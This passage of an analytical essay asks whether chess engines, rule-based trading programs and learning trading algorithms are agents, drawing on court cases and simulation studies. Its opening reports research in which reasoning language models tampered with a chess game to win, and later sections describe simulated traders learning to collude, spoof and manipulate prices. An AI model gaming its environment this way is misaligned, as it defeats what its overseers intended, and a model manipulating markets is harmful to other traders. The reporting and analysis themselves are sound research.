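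Training probably explains much of the difference between models. TIME notes that o1-preview and R1 were among the first language models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and Ladish thinks that rewarding models for solving hard problems makes them "relentless". But o1 and o3-mini came from the same line of reasoning models as o1-preview, and Palisade's Dmitrii Volkov suggested that OpenAI had tightened their safeguards. Training may therefore make a model more likely to tamper with a game, and later training may reduce that tendency.

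These results don't refute the post's prediction that training a language model to play chess would not give it a desire to win. Palisade's models had practiced many kinds of problems, and the researchers told them to win. A fairer test would train a language model only on legal chess and then give it access to the computer without telling it to win.

The role of knowledge is harder to measure. In four of CheatBench's other tasks, Phan and colleagues recorded separately whether a model found the clue to a way of cheating and whether it then cheated. Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the clues than newer models did and were less likely to cheat after finding one. Both differences contributed to the newer models' higher rates of cheating.

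To tamper with a game on purpose, a system needs both access to the computer and some knowledge of what it can do there. If either is missing, its rate of deliberate tampering is zero, however it was trained, so it would be a mistake to assign each factor a percentage. Stockfish lacks both. Giving it the same access as o1-preview would not lead it to tamper on purpose, because its model of the world would still contain only the board.

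## Is a rule-based trading program only its owner's tool?

Like a chess engine, a trading program has a small action space, but its outputs can cost strangers a lot of money. Courts have therefore had to look closely at how such programs work, including those that only follow hand-written rules.

### How a market maker's program works

A market maker offers to both buy and sell the same asset and earns the difference between the two prices. The Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019) describes a program that the market maker B2C2 used to trade cryptocurrencies on 15 exchanges. The program first retrieves an exchange's order book, which lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell, along with B2C2's own balances and orders. It then computes new prices, which usually improve slightly on the best offers in the book but keep a minimum gap between B2C2's buying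 and selling prices. Finally, it sends instructions to place, change or cancel orders.

Suppose the best offer to buy a coin is 99 dollars and the best offer to sell is 101. The program might offer to buy at 99.10 and sell at 100.90, and it makes 1.80 if other traders accept both offers. If traders only sell to the program, B2C2 accumulates coins and loses money if the price drops. The program therefore tracks what B2C2 holds on all the exchanges and stops buying a currency when B2C2 has too much of it.

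No one approves the individual orders. In April 2017, B2C2's only human traders were its two founders, who monitored the program during business hours.

### The trades of 19 April 2017

Quoine ran an exchange and was also by far its largest market maker. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) traces the dispute to 13 April 2017, when Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its own quoting program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Someone had switched off the warning message that would have reported this. Over the next six days, the existing orders gradually ran out.

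Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine and would eventually have to buy it back. The exchange's software used the order book to estimate what this would cost, so the estimate rose as the book emptied. Late on 19 April, the software calculated that the customers might not be able to repay, and it placed orders to buy ether for them at the best price available, however high. After these orders had used up the cheaper offers, only B2C2's were left, at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoins for one ether.

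B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether, about 250 times the going rate. That rate had been about 0.04 bitcoins per ether, at which the ether would have brought about 12 bitcoins. The trial court counted seven trades and the Court of Appeal counted 13.

The price of 10 came from a fallback added by Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who wrote most of the program. The program calculated its prices from other traders' offers, so an empty order book would have caused an error. Boonen therefore made it always add an artificial offer to its internal copy of the book. According to the Singapore International Commercial Court, the artificial price was at first close to infinity and later came to about 50 bitcoins. In June 2016, Boonen set a separate fallback for each pair of currencies and chose 10 for ether. He wanted a price that the exchange would not reject and that B2C2 "would not regret"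 if someone accepted it.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

### Whose knowledge counts

Under Singapore law, a court can undo a contract if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew about it, or should have known and behaved improperly. But no person on either side knew of these trades until they were over. The courts therefore had to decide whose knowledge to consider.

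Simon Thorley, the trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court, held that the programs had "no mind of their own" and compared them to a robot on an assembly line and a kitchen blender. To find the purpose behind a blender's operation, one looks to the person who put in the ingredients and started it. For a trading program, he thought one should look to the programmer, because whoever switches the program on has little influence on what it does.

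Four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed. They asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the fallback, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and whether he meant to profit from this. They also considered what he or anyone else running the program learned before the trades took place. If later knowledge didn't count, a firm could discover a fault at an exchange, leave its program running to exploit it, and defend itself by saying that the code was written earlier.

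The majority found that Boonen had mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2. He could have known of the mistake only by foreseeing a "perfect storm" that began with Quoine's passwords. The majority also held that the borrowers were wrong about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, although it lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoins in trust.

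Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening that night would have concluded. Any such trader would have seen that something had gone badly wrong, and Boonen did. At 6:15 the next morning he sent Quoine an email with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine reverse the trades, since this would not have harmed anyone who had relied on them. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them do not agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction.

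Mance's test has the advantage of using the information available when the trades happened. Under the majority's test, a programmer who gives little thought to what might go wrong is in a fairly strong position, although the reference to what he should have known limits this. The majority's best argument is that both sides chose to trade without a final human check, so a court that adds one afterwards changes what they agreed to. None of the judges asked what the program itself knew, and they disagreed about which human knowledge should count instead.

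### Deterministic programs

The majority's reasoning depends on the program being deterministic, by which they mean both that it always gives the same output for the same input and that it can't develop its own responses to new conditions. They treat these as the same property, but a program can have the first without the second. The self-tuning heating controller, for example, always responds to the same readings in the same way, yet it changes its rule when its heater reverses. Choosing prices by lottery would make a program unpredictable but wouldn't bring it any closer to being an agent.

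The second property is close to what the adaptation test measures, and it gives a better reason to look to the programmer. B2C2's program could not revise its fallback price in response to events, so only Boonen's reasons explain why that price was 10. If the program had learned the price from past trades, his reasons would explain much less.

### A program built as a decoy

The courts found Boonen's motives innocent. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), decided by the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, concerns a trader who had a program built to deceive. In 2011, Coscia used it for spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel.

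In one round of copper trading, the program offered to sell five contracts at 32,755, slightly above the market price. It then placed much larger orders to buy, at 32,740, 32,745 and 32,750. Other traders saw what looked like strong demand, the price rose, and someone bought the five contracts. The program then did the reverse, placing a small order to buy at 32,750 and offering to sell 184 contracts at prices that moved down toward it, until the price fell and the small order went through. It cancelled the large orders immediately. The sequence took about two-thirds of a second, and Coscia made 1.4 million dollars by repeating it tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks.

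Cancelling orders is normal, and B2C2's program did it too. The US statute defines spoofing by the intent to cancel before anyone accepts the order, so prosecutors had to prove what Coscia intended. Jeremiah Park, who designed the software, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park wrote the program to cancel the large orders once a short time had passed, another trader had accepted part of one, or the small order was complete. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* notes that the court took these conditions as a sign that the program was designed to keep the large orders from being filled.

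The trading record supported this account. On one exchange, only 0.5% of Coscia's large orders resulted in trades, compared with about 52% of his small ones. Coscia replied that his orders were real and that anyone could have accepted them. A jury convicted him, the trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence. JPMorgan traders later argued that their spoof orders did not misrepresent an essential part of the bargain. The same appeals court rejected this argument in August 2025. Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, summarizes the case as holding that spoofing is fraud.

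Coscia's program misled other traders, but this doesn't show that misleading them was its goal. A wooden duck can deceive real ducks, but it is the hunter who intends the deceit. None of Park's three conditions refers to what other traders believe. If those traders had stopped reacting to large orders, the program would have kept placing them until Coscia asked for something else. Here the design-intent test explains the behavior well, because Coscia's instructions account for both the large orders and the rules for cancelling them.

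### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The main indexes were already down more than 4% when they suddenly fell another 5 to 6%, according to the summary reprinted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones average was down nearly 1,000 points at one stage.

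Mother Jones (2010) quotes the report's account of how it started. At 2:32 p.m., a large investor, which the magazine names as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". High-frequency traders and other buyers absorbed the first sales, but volume rose, so the program sold faster.

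A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could get out of hand. Suppose other traders exchange 50,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons and also resell each of the program's contracts k times within the minute. If the program sold s contracts in the last minute, it will now sell

0.09 × (50,000 + (1 + k)s)

If nobody resells the program's contracts, its sales settle at about 4,900 contracts a minute. If other traders resell each contract four times, its sales settle at about 8,200. With eleven resales, its sales never settle, because each contract it sells adds 1.08 contracts to its sales in the next minute. The program then sells faster and faster until its order is complete, even if no new investor wants to buy.

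This is feedback, but it works in the opposite direction from a thermostat's. A thermostat heats a cold room until it no longer needs heating, whereas the program's selling in this market led it to sell more. The program did keep its sales close to a fixed share of recent volume, much as a thermostat keeps a room close to a fixed temperature, but nothing in its rule would have slowed its selling when the price collapsed.

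In *Crash Cart*, a statement on the report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day, and buyers were already scarce. Other traders then spread the disruption from one market to the next.

The design-intent test classifies the selling program as a tool for selling contracts, which did what its owner had set it to do. The test can't classify the market as a whole, because nobody designed the combination of programs and people that produced the crash. The same problem arises with the accidental copy of a heating controller, which nobody designed either. There is no good reason to think the market had a goal of its own. The fall in prices served no apparent purpose, and prices rebounded almost at once, so nothing in the market was working to keep them low.

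An unintended result can come from an accident or from a system that pursues something its makers did not want. The design-intent test classes both as departures from the plan, so distinguishing them requires one of the other tests. The Quoine trades were an accident, since the programs on both sides worked as programmed and nobody had planned the combined result.

### Responsibility and agency

Whether a program is an agent and who should answer for its actions are separate questions. A company may have to pay for damage caused by its delivery driver, who is clearly an agent, or by its collapsed dam, which clearly is not. A toddler pursues goals but is not legally responsible for the results. A ruling that an owner must pay for what a program did therefore does not settle whether the program is an agent.

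Courts can often decide who is responsible without discussing agency. The Singapore Court of Appeal relied on an English case about insurers whose software issued policies automatically. The insurers were bound by these policies even before they knew about them, because they had set the terms in advance and invited brokers to use the software. The judges in that case compared the software to a car park ticket machine, whose owner makes the offer by keeping the machine ready to take money.

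The legal term "agent" can be misleading, because the law can call a program an agent in the sense that an estate agent is one and still deny that it has a will of its own. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly all US states have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without a person reviewing each action. Two such programs can make a contract that binds the people who use them, even if no human knows about it. The drafters' commentary nonetheless calls an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it.

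Quoine had asked the trial court to treat trading algorithms as the legal agents of their owners. Thorley declined to say anything general about the legal relationship between programs and the people who control them. Oxford Law Blogs (2019) points out that the court refused to personify the software but accepted Quoine's argument that the programmer's knowledge and intentions were relevant. These positions are consistent, because one can look for the purpose behind a blender or a trading program without attributing a purpose to the machine.

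Thorley expected the law to change for artificial intelligence, where a computer might "be said to have a mind of its own", and the appeal judges confined their rule to deterministic programs. A program that learned to spoof without instructions would also pose a practical problem, because no one like Jeremiah Park could testify that someone had asked for a decoy.

### How the tests classify rule-based traders

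All three programs are tools if judged by what their designers intended. B2C2's was for making markets, Coscia's for deceiving other traders, and the investor's for selling contracts. They are also tools on Dretske's account, because people's reasons explain why each program connects its inputs to its outputs.

They also fail the adaptation test. Suppose the exchange had started charging B2C2 a large fee for every cancelled order. The program read its balances in every cycle, so the fee would have shown up in its data, but it would have kept cancelling orders by the same rules. Boonen would have had to change them, so the program could have adapted only together with him. He had made a similar change in 2016, when B2C2 began trading the volatile South African rand and he decided that one fallback price for all currencies was no longer safe.

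The result of a mechanistic test depends more on the particular program. B2C2's program contains a model of the market, its internal copy of the order book, but this represents only current offers and the artificial one. As the judgments describe it, the program does not predict how other traders will react to its orders or compare several possible orders by their results. It therefore lacks the "outcome model" that Miehling and colleagues require. Another hand-written program could have one if it estimated how far sales of different sizes would push down the price, then chose the cheapest way to sell 75,000 contracts. This would be a search over actions, like a chess engine's, even though a programmer had written every line. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the investor on 6 May could also have used a broker or managed the sale personally. A person could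 then have made this comparison.

The behavioral test gives the least uniform results. The rule "sell 9% of the last minute's volume" describes the investor's program better than any goal would, so it is a device. B2C2's program is harder to describe by its rules, because the first layer of its code alone contains 12 strategies that work in sequence. An outsider who can't see the code might describe its behavior better by assuming that it aims to earn the difference between buying and selling prices without holding too much of any currency. This goal covers quoting, cancelling and pausing, which have little else in common, so it meets Bennett's condition. In an ordinary market, the test may well classify B2C2's program as an agent.

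The same assumption works less well for 19 April. A seller trying to make as much money as possible from desperate buyers would have offered ether as soon as the other offers ran out. B2C2's program did not do so at once, because it had recently sold so much ether on other exchanges that its risk limits held back further sales. When it did offer ether, the price came from the number Boonen had typed in ten months earlier.

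## Do trading algorithms that learn to collude or manipulate act strategically?

Boonen chose the price at which B2C2's program sold its ether, and Coscia asked for a decoy. But a trading program that learns from its profits can end up with a rule that nobody chose or asked for. In simulations, such programs have learned to hold back from competing with each other, to spoof, and to push a price up before selling.

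In game theory, a strategy is a rule that gives an action for every situation that could arise, including a rival trading too much. Two programs that behave the same way in ordinary trading may therefore follow different strategies. Telling them apart requires creating a situation in which they would act differently.

### How Q-learning works

Q-learning is one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a value for every combination of situation and action, which estimates how much profit will follow if it takes that action in that situation. It usually takes the action with the highest value, but it sometimes explores by picking one at random. After each trade, it updates the value of the action it took:

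new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + ρ × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate α determines how much the latest result counts compared with earlier ones, and the discount factor ρ determines how much later profits count compared with immediate ones. If ρ is 0.95, a dollar earned 14 periods from now counts for about half as much as a dollar earned today. The table contains no information about other traders or how prices form.

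### Two informed traders in a simulated market

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) puts Q-learning traders into a version of the Kyle market, a standard model of trading on private information. In each period, two informed traders learn what an asset is worth and place their orders, while "noise traders" buy or sell at random. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and sets the price, so large orders move the price against the traders who place them. The market also has investors who buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above, without estimating the asset's current value.

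Each informed trader sees the asset's current value, previous value and previous price. It can't see the other informed trader's orders or communicate with that trader. It chooses one of 15 order sizes in each of 3,100 possible situations. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 separate sessions for each set of conditions and continued each session until no trader's policy had changed for a million periods.

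A made-up example illustrates what the informed traders could gain by buying less. Suppose the asset is worth 12 dollars more than the market expects, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1 dollar.

| Units bought | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy 4 | $16 | $16 |
| Both buy 3 | $18 | $18 |
| First buys 4, second buys 3 | $20 | $15 |

Each trader earns more by buying 4 units, whatever the other does, so when they compete, each makes a profit of 16 dollars. If they formed a cartel and split what a single buyer would earn, each would make 18 dollars.

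In the simulations, the traders earned more than the competitive profit at every level of noise. With little noise, their profits were about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, or about 10% above the competitive level.

### Price triggers

Dou and colleagues found that the traders reach these profits in two ways. If there is little noise and many investors ignore the asset's current value, the price shows fairly accurately how much the informed traders bought. The traders then learn a price-trigger strategy. In the example, each would buy 3 units if the last price was about what it would be when each trader buys 3, and 4 units if the last price was higher.

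The punishment makes cheating unprofitable. A trader that buys 4 units gains 2 dollars once and then loses 2 dollars in each period of punishment. With a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of punishment count as a loss of about 3.70 dollars.

Dou and colleagues offer a tentative explanation of how Q-learning traders learn to collude without reasoning about each other. Early in training, both traders often act at random, and aggressive trading looks best in every situation. As exploration fades, both therefore trade aggressively, the price keeps moving a long way, and the traders learn that this situation brings little profit. The value they assign to trading aggressively after a normal price then falls too, because it leads back to the unprofitable situation. Eventually it drops below the value of cautious trading, and both traders switch. They still trade aggressively after a large price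 movement, which punishes cheating. Dou and colleagues describe the process as pattern recognition, without any understanding that punishment discourages cheating.

### Learning from bad luck

When there is a lot of noise, a trader can infer little from the price about what the other trader did, so price triggers can't work. The traders still hold back, but for a different reason.

As an illustration, suppose a trader values an aggressive trade at 10 and a cautious one at 8, and these values are correct on average. It makes the aggressive trade, but the noise traders happen to push the price the wrong way, and it loses 10. If the learning rate is 0.2 and we ignore later profits, the new value is

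0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6

The trader now switches from the aggressive trade to the cautious one, so it gets no further results to offset the unlucky loss. It would take four aggressive trades with average results to raise the aggressive trade's value above 8 again, and the trader is unlikely to make them once it has almost stopped exploring.

Good luck has no such lasting effect. If the aggressive trade had earned 30, its value would have risen to 14. The trader would then have kept making it, and later results would have brought the value back toward 10. Aggressive trades have more variable results, so they are more likely to produce a loss large enough that the trader gives them up. Dou and colleagues call this "over-pruning" and compare it to risk aversion. A lower learning rate reduces the problem, since at a rate of 0.01 the same loss would lower the value only to 9.8.

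Both traders make this mistake, and each benefits from the other's caution. Dou and colleagues call the result collusion through "artificial stupidity", which they contrast with the "artificial intelligence" of price triggers.

### Forcing a trader to cheat

Profits alone don't distinguish the two mechanisms. In the main simulations, each trader earned about 54 units per period on average, whether there was little noise or a thousand times as much.

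After training, Dou and colleagues forced one trader to trade more aggressively for a single period. This raised its profit in that period and lowered the other trader's. With little noise, both traders then traded aggressively in the next period and earned less than usual, and the effect faded over the following periods. With a lot of noise, the other trader didn't react, and the first trader went back to its usual orders.

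Other changes to the simulation also separate the mechanisms.

| Change | Little noise: price triggers | Much noise: learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| One trader has to cheat for one period | Both trade aggressively in the next period | The other trader doesn't react |
| Noise increases | Extra profit falls | Extra profit rises |
| Later profits count for more | Extra profit rises | Extra profit hardly changes |
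| The learning rate rises | The effect depends on how quickly exploration fades | Extra profit rises |

Price triggers deter cheating only if traders put enough weight on later profits. In the earlier example, if the discount factor were 0.5, even an endless punishment would only cancel the 2 dollars gained by cheating, so the threat would not deter a trader. Learning bias involves no threat, so changing the discount factor has almost no effect on it.

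In another experiment, Dou and colleagues moved the price with a random shock while both traders behaved as usual. A shock equal to about 0.25% of a typical order did not change what the traders did next. Shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to similarly aggressive trading, which is consistent with a threshold rule. The traders therefore punish a large enough price change even when neither has cheated. When Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the traders' inputs, the extra profit disappeared.

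Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the low-noise traders follow a strategy that discourages cheating, at least in this market. The strategy is not a perfect equilibrium in the game-theoretic sense, although numerical checks found no small deviation that would benefit a trader.

### Is it collusion?

The economists Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that algorithms can seem to collude because they explore too little, instead of through sophisticated cooperation. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) likewise notes that limited exploration, or exploration that fades too quickly, can by itself raise profits above the competitive level. This describes the high-noise traders well, but it doesn't explain the punishment that the low-noise traders carry out.

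Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, make the forced-deviation test more precise. They copy a running market, force a trader to cheat in one copy, and use the same random numbers in both, so that any difference comes from the cheating. Their Q-learning traders closed 86% of the gap between competitive and cartel trading, but did not respond to a cheater, who gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. A trader that considered only immediate profit traded even more cautiously, although the prospect of later punishment could not have affected its choices. The caution disappeared when the traders could also learn what other orders would have earned, which supports the learning-bias explanation.

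When Tran and Yu reduced the noise, their traders responded weakly, and cheating was still profitable. Dou and colleagues argue that price triggers require both little noise and many investors who ignore the asset's current value. The market Tran and Yu describe has no such investors, so the two sets of results may both be right, even though they seem to conflict.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". To collude, he writes, is "to have a secret agreement, with a connotation of wrongdoing", yet Dou and colleagues say their traders have no agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the ordinary sense of the word, but Dou and colleagues deliberately define it only by behavior. Their definition requires that traders earn more than they would under competition, and that each could gain in the short run by deviating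 at the others' expense.

That definition covers both mechanisms, while Brown's excludes both. Tran and Yu's falls in between, counting a restrained outcome as collusion only if someone enforces it, whatever rule produces the enforcement. Theirs is the most useful for deciding whether traders act strategically, because it separates traders that would respond to a cheater from those that would not. It doesn't imply that the program did anything wrong, so one can accept it and still agree with Brown that nobody made a secret agreement.

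### Frozen traders that punish

Koulouris and Campajola found punishment in a different task. A trader who has to sell a large holding usually spreads the sales out, because selling quickly lowers the price. In their simulation, two neural networks each sell 100 units of the same asset over ten periods, and each one's sales also lower the price for the other. Each network receives past prices and its own past trades, but no direct information about the other's trades.

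In all ten pairs of traders that Koulouris and Campajola trained, both traders sold at a lower cost than they would have under competition, by selling less at the start. To find a profitable way to cheat, they trained a new trader against a fixed copy of the average selling schedule. They then froze the original traders and forced one of them to begin with the new trader's first sale. From the second period to the fifth, the other trader sold faster than usual, which lowered the price while the cheater still had units to sell. In all 10,000 test cases, the cheater lost more from this response than it had gained by cheating.

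The response cost the punishing trader almost nothing on average. Koulouris and Campajola also found other schedules that would have been more profitable for it and less harmful to the cheater. They take this as evidence that the traders learned to punish, though imperfect training could also explain why a trader didn't find its most profitable response. Because the traders see only prices, the same policy could also be described as "sell faster if the price is unexpectedly low", and it would have the same effect on a cheater under either description.

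These results cover only one kind of cheating, two traders and almost no random price movement. But they show that a program can punish cheating without continuing to learn. The traders' policies were frozen and already included the response to cheating, much as a thermostat's policy already includes turning on the heater when the room is cold.

### Language models as traders

Tran and Yu also tested language models as traders, describing the market to them in ordinary words. No model punished a cheater unless instructed to. Models given that instruction did punish cheaters, so the test could detect punishment.

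Some language models nevertheless appeared to collude. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, Qwen3-8B scored −5.10 in a market with few random orders from noise traders and 1.37 in one with many. A trader should place larger orders when there are more random orders to hide among, but Qwen3-8B hardly changed the size of its orders. Its trading therefore looked very competitive in the first market and more restrained than a cartel's in the second.

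Training didn't necessarily make a model act strategically either. After practicing against copies of itself, a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned to place an order equal to the asset value shown in its instructions. In one market, this earned about 15% more than competing would have, roughly what a cartel would earn. But the model didn't react at all when other traders cheated, and it traded the same way when it was the only informed trader.

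Tran and Yu found the clearest contrast in a simulated game in which two sellers set prices. They trained one version of the small model against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that often undercut it. When each version then played against its own copy, both charged about twice their costs and earned about 50% more than they would have under competition. A seller that cut its price by 10% gained against the first version, which had learned to avoid punishment but not to punish. The same cut lost money against the second version, which had learned to match price cuts. The second kind of training did not work reliably, producing sellers that punished effectively in only four of nine runs.

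The models' writing was also a poor guide to their behavior. When the traders could send messages, 79–84% of Qwen3-8B's messages proposed acting together, but none threatened punishment and no trader responded to cheating. In the pricing game, several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. A language model's statements about its own plans are therefore weaker evidence of intent than the testimony in Coscia's case, at least until someone checks them against its behavior.

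### Learning to manipulate a price

In 2022, the computer scientist David Byrd put a reinforcement learning trader into a simulated stock market and rewarded it only for profit. It learned to spoof on its own. When Byrd added a penalty for order patterns that resembled spoofing, the trader avoided them and stayed profitable, although spoofing would have earned it more.

Unlike Coscia's program, a trader like Byrd's would probably give up spoofing if other traders stopped reacting to its orders while it was still learning, because the deceptive orders would no longer bring in money. We could then reasonably say that the trader used deception as a means to profit, even if it had no concept of deception.

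*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) simulates a market in which a formula sets the price, so the trader has nobody to deceive. Each order has a lasting effect on the price that grows more slowly than the order's size, so several small purchases can raise the price by more than one sale of the same total size lowers it.

Suppose that buying one share raises the price by 1 dollar and selling four at once lowers it by 2 dollars. Each order trades at the average of the prices before and after it. Starting from a price of 100 dollars, the trader buys four shares one at a time for a total of 408 dollars, which raises the price to 104 dollars. It then sells all four at once for 103 dollars each and receives 412 dollars, a profit of 4 dollars. If the sale had lowered the price by 4 dollars, the trader would have broken even.

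Tsaknaki and colleagues required their trader to begin and end with no shares, so manipulation was the only way to make a profit. The trader had 21 steps and was not given the formula. After 500 practice rounds, it had learned to buy during the first 20 steps and sell everything in the last.

They compared this trader with a method that was given the correct form of the formula but had to estimate its numbers from data. The learning trader made more money when random price movements were of medium size. The other method did better when the movements were small, because it could estimate the numbers accurately. When the movements were large, even a strategy calculated from the true numbers did not make a statistically significant profit.

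Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that their reward formula gave the trader immediate credit for buying. When they reversed the sign of that part of the formula, the trader sold first instead. The early purchases are therefore weak evidence that the trader had connected them with the later sale, which makes the learned scheme look less like a plan. The scheme is also not strategic in the sense that price triggers are, because the formula does not respond to threats and has no interests of its own.

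### Simulations and live markets

All of these results come from simulations, and none of the studies documents a trading program that learned to collude or manipulate prices in a live market. Dou and colleagues mention a remark by Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, that machines in high-frequency trading already show cooperative behavior without human input, but this remark is not a documented case. They also cite evidence that pricing software raised prices at German gas stations, which is closer to a real example but does not involve trading.

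Real markets would make some of this learning difficult. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, traders needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a policy. At one trade per second, day and night, that would take about eight months to 1,600 years. A firm could avoid the wait by training its program in a simulator, but the program might learn strategies that work only there. Dou and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and note that actual trading programs may use methods other than Q-learning.

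The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred. An outsider who saw only profits and prices could not tell price triggers from learning bias, and a forced-deviation test needs either access to the programs or a good copy of the market.

### How the four tests classify these traders

All of these programs are tools for making money or selling cheaply, if judged by what their designers intended. But an instruction to maximize profit explains a learned strategy less well than Coscia's instructions explained his program's orders, because it fits honest trading, spoofing and price triggers equally well.

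The behavioral test gives different results for a finished policy and for the process that produced it. A simple rule describes a frozen price-trigger trader: trade cautiously after a normal price and aggressively after a suspicious one. The goal of long-term profit predicts much the same behavior but also requires a description of the market and the other trader, so the rule is probably simpler. When the collusion comes from learning bias, a rule does even better, because the goal predicts profitable aggressive trades that the trader never makes, unless we also assume it mistakenly believes they lose money. But the goal would be more useful to an observer who watched price-trigger traders learn under many conditions, because it would help explain why they hold back when later profits matter, compete when those profits matter little, and stop colluding when they can't see the last price.

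A lenient mechanistic test counts the Q-learning trader as an agent because the trader compares the estimated profits of 15 possible orders and chooses the best. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained chose its moves in a similar way. A test that requires a world model would exclude the Q-learning trader, whose table doesn't predict the next price or represent the other trader. The networks that Koulouris and Campajola trained might represent more than that table does, but nobody has yet looked inside them to check.

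The result of the adaptation test depends on whether the trader is still learning. Suppose the exchange introduces a large fee on orders of the size that a Q-learning trader usually places. If the trader is still updating its table, its estimated value for these orders will fall until it chooses another size. A frozen copy will keep placing them and paying the fee.

Even a trader that keeps learning may adapt only to some changes. If the exchange instead paid a bonus for larger orders, a trader that had stopped exploring would never place one and so would never discover the bonus. It would adapt when its usual orders became less profitable, but not when orders it never places became more profitable. The same asymmetry produces learning bias. To pass the test fully, a trader therefore needs to keep exploring as well as updating its table.

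Strategic behavior and adaptation can therefore occur separately. The frozen traders in Koulouris and Campajola's paper discourage cheating but would not revise their policies if the market changed. A Q-learning trader in a market without rivals could adapt to many kinds of changes but would have no one to act strategically toward.

### Whose goal is profit?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes a system's design objective, what its makers designed or selected it to do well, from the system's own goals. He points out that a system can achieve its design objective very well without understanding what the objective is or how its actions contribute to it. One of his examples is an AI that plays the stock market very well without understanding how its trading affects society.

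Profit is clearly the design objective of the Q-learning traders, but whether it is also their own goal is harder to say. Ngo associates having goals of one's own with several abilities that come in degrees, including considering long plans, judging them by their outcomes, and understanding that one is part of the world one acts on. A trader's table of values gives it a little of the ability to judge by outcomes and practically none of the others, so by this standard profit is at most barely the trader's own goal.

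The adaptation test sets a lower standard because it requires only that the trader would change its policy to keep making money, not that it understand what money is. A trader that keeps learning and exploring meets this standard without its designers' help. Once someone freezes its policy, that policy still reflects the profits it made in training, but nothing in the program would move it toward profit if the market changed, so profit is then only its design objective.

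None of these traders has collusion as a goal, and Dou and colleagues did not design their simulated traders to collude. Traders that use price triggers hold back as a means to profit, and they would probably stop if holding back became unprofitable while they were still learning. For traders with a learning bias, holding back is not a means to profit, because each would earn more by trading aggressively. They earn more than they would under competition only because the other trader also holds back.

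## How should one choose between conflicting verdicts?

In an ordinary market, the behavioral test may well classify B2C2's program as an agent, while the design-intent test classifies it as a tool and the adaptation test finds an agent only if we count Boonen as part of the system. A regulator of such programs can't act on all these results at once. One could trust one's intuition about the case, choose the test that fits one's purpose, describe several properties without giving a verdict, or deny that there is a single fact for the tests to find.

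### Trusting intuition

Hardly anyone would keep a test that counts the rock in the pipe as an agent. Intuitions about thermostats can't settle the dispute in the same way, because they differ even among people who have thought hard about the question. Searle took it as a plain fact that thermostats have no beliefs. *The Road to Wanting*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book about the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts a rock that rolls downhill with an object that keeps changing course to avoid ravines on its way down. Only the second behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom. By this standard, a thermostat is one of the simplest mechanisms with "wantlike" behavior.

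Experiments suggest that such intuitions depend partly on superficial cues. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* describes a study in which infants aged 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to an unfamiliar furry brown box that answered with varying beeps. The article cites this as one of many studies in which infants treat the ability to converse as a sign of agency. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites research showing that people's judgments about the mental states of AI systems depend heavily on features such as physical appearance.

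These intuitions reflect more than appearance. The box beeped in reply to the adult, and most definitions of an agent require a system to respond to its surroundings. But this is a weak cue, since the payroll program also responds to its input. The self-tuning controller and the ordinary thermostat might look identical on a wall, although only the controller changes its rule when the heater reverses. If a manufacturer put the ordinary thermostat in a furry case and made it beep when people spoke to it, people would probably be more inclined to see it as an agent, although it would control the heater exactly as before. Researchers don't seem to have asked adults to classify thermostats, chess engines and trading programs in an experiment, so we don't know most people's intuitions about them.

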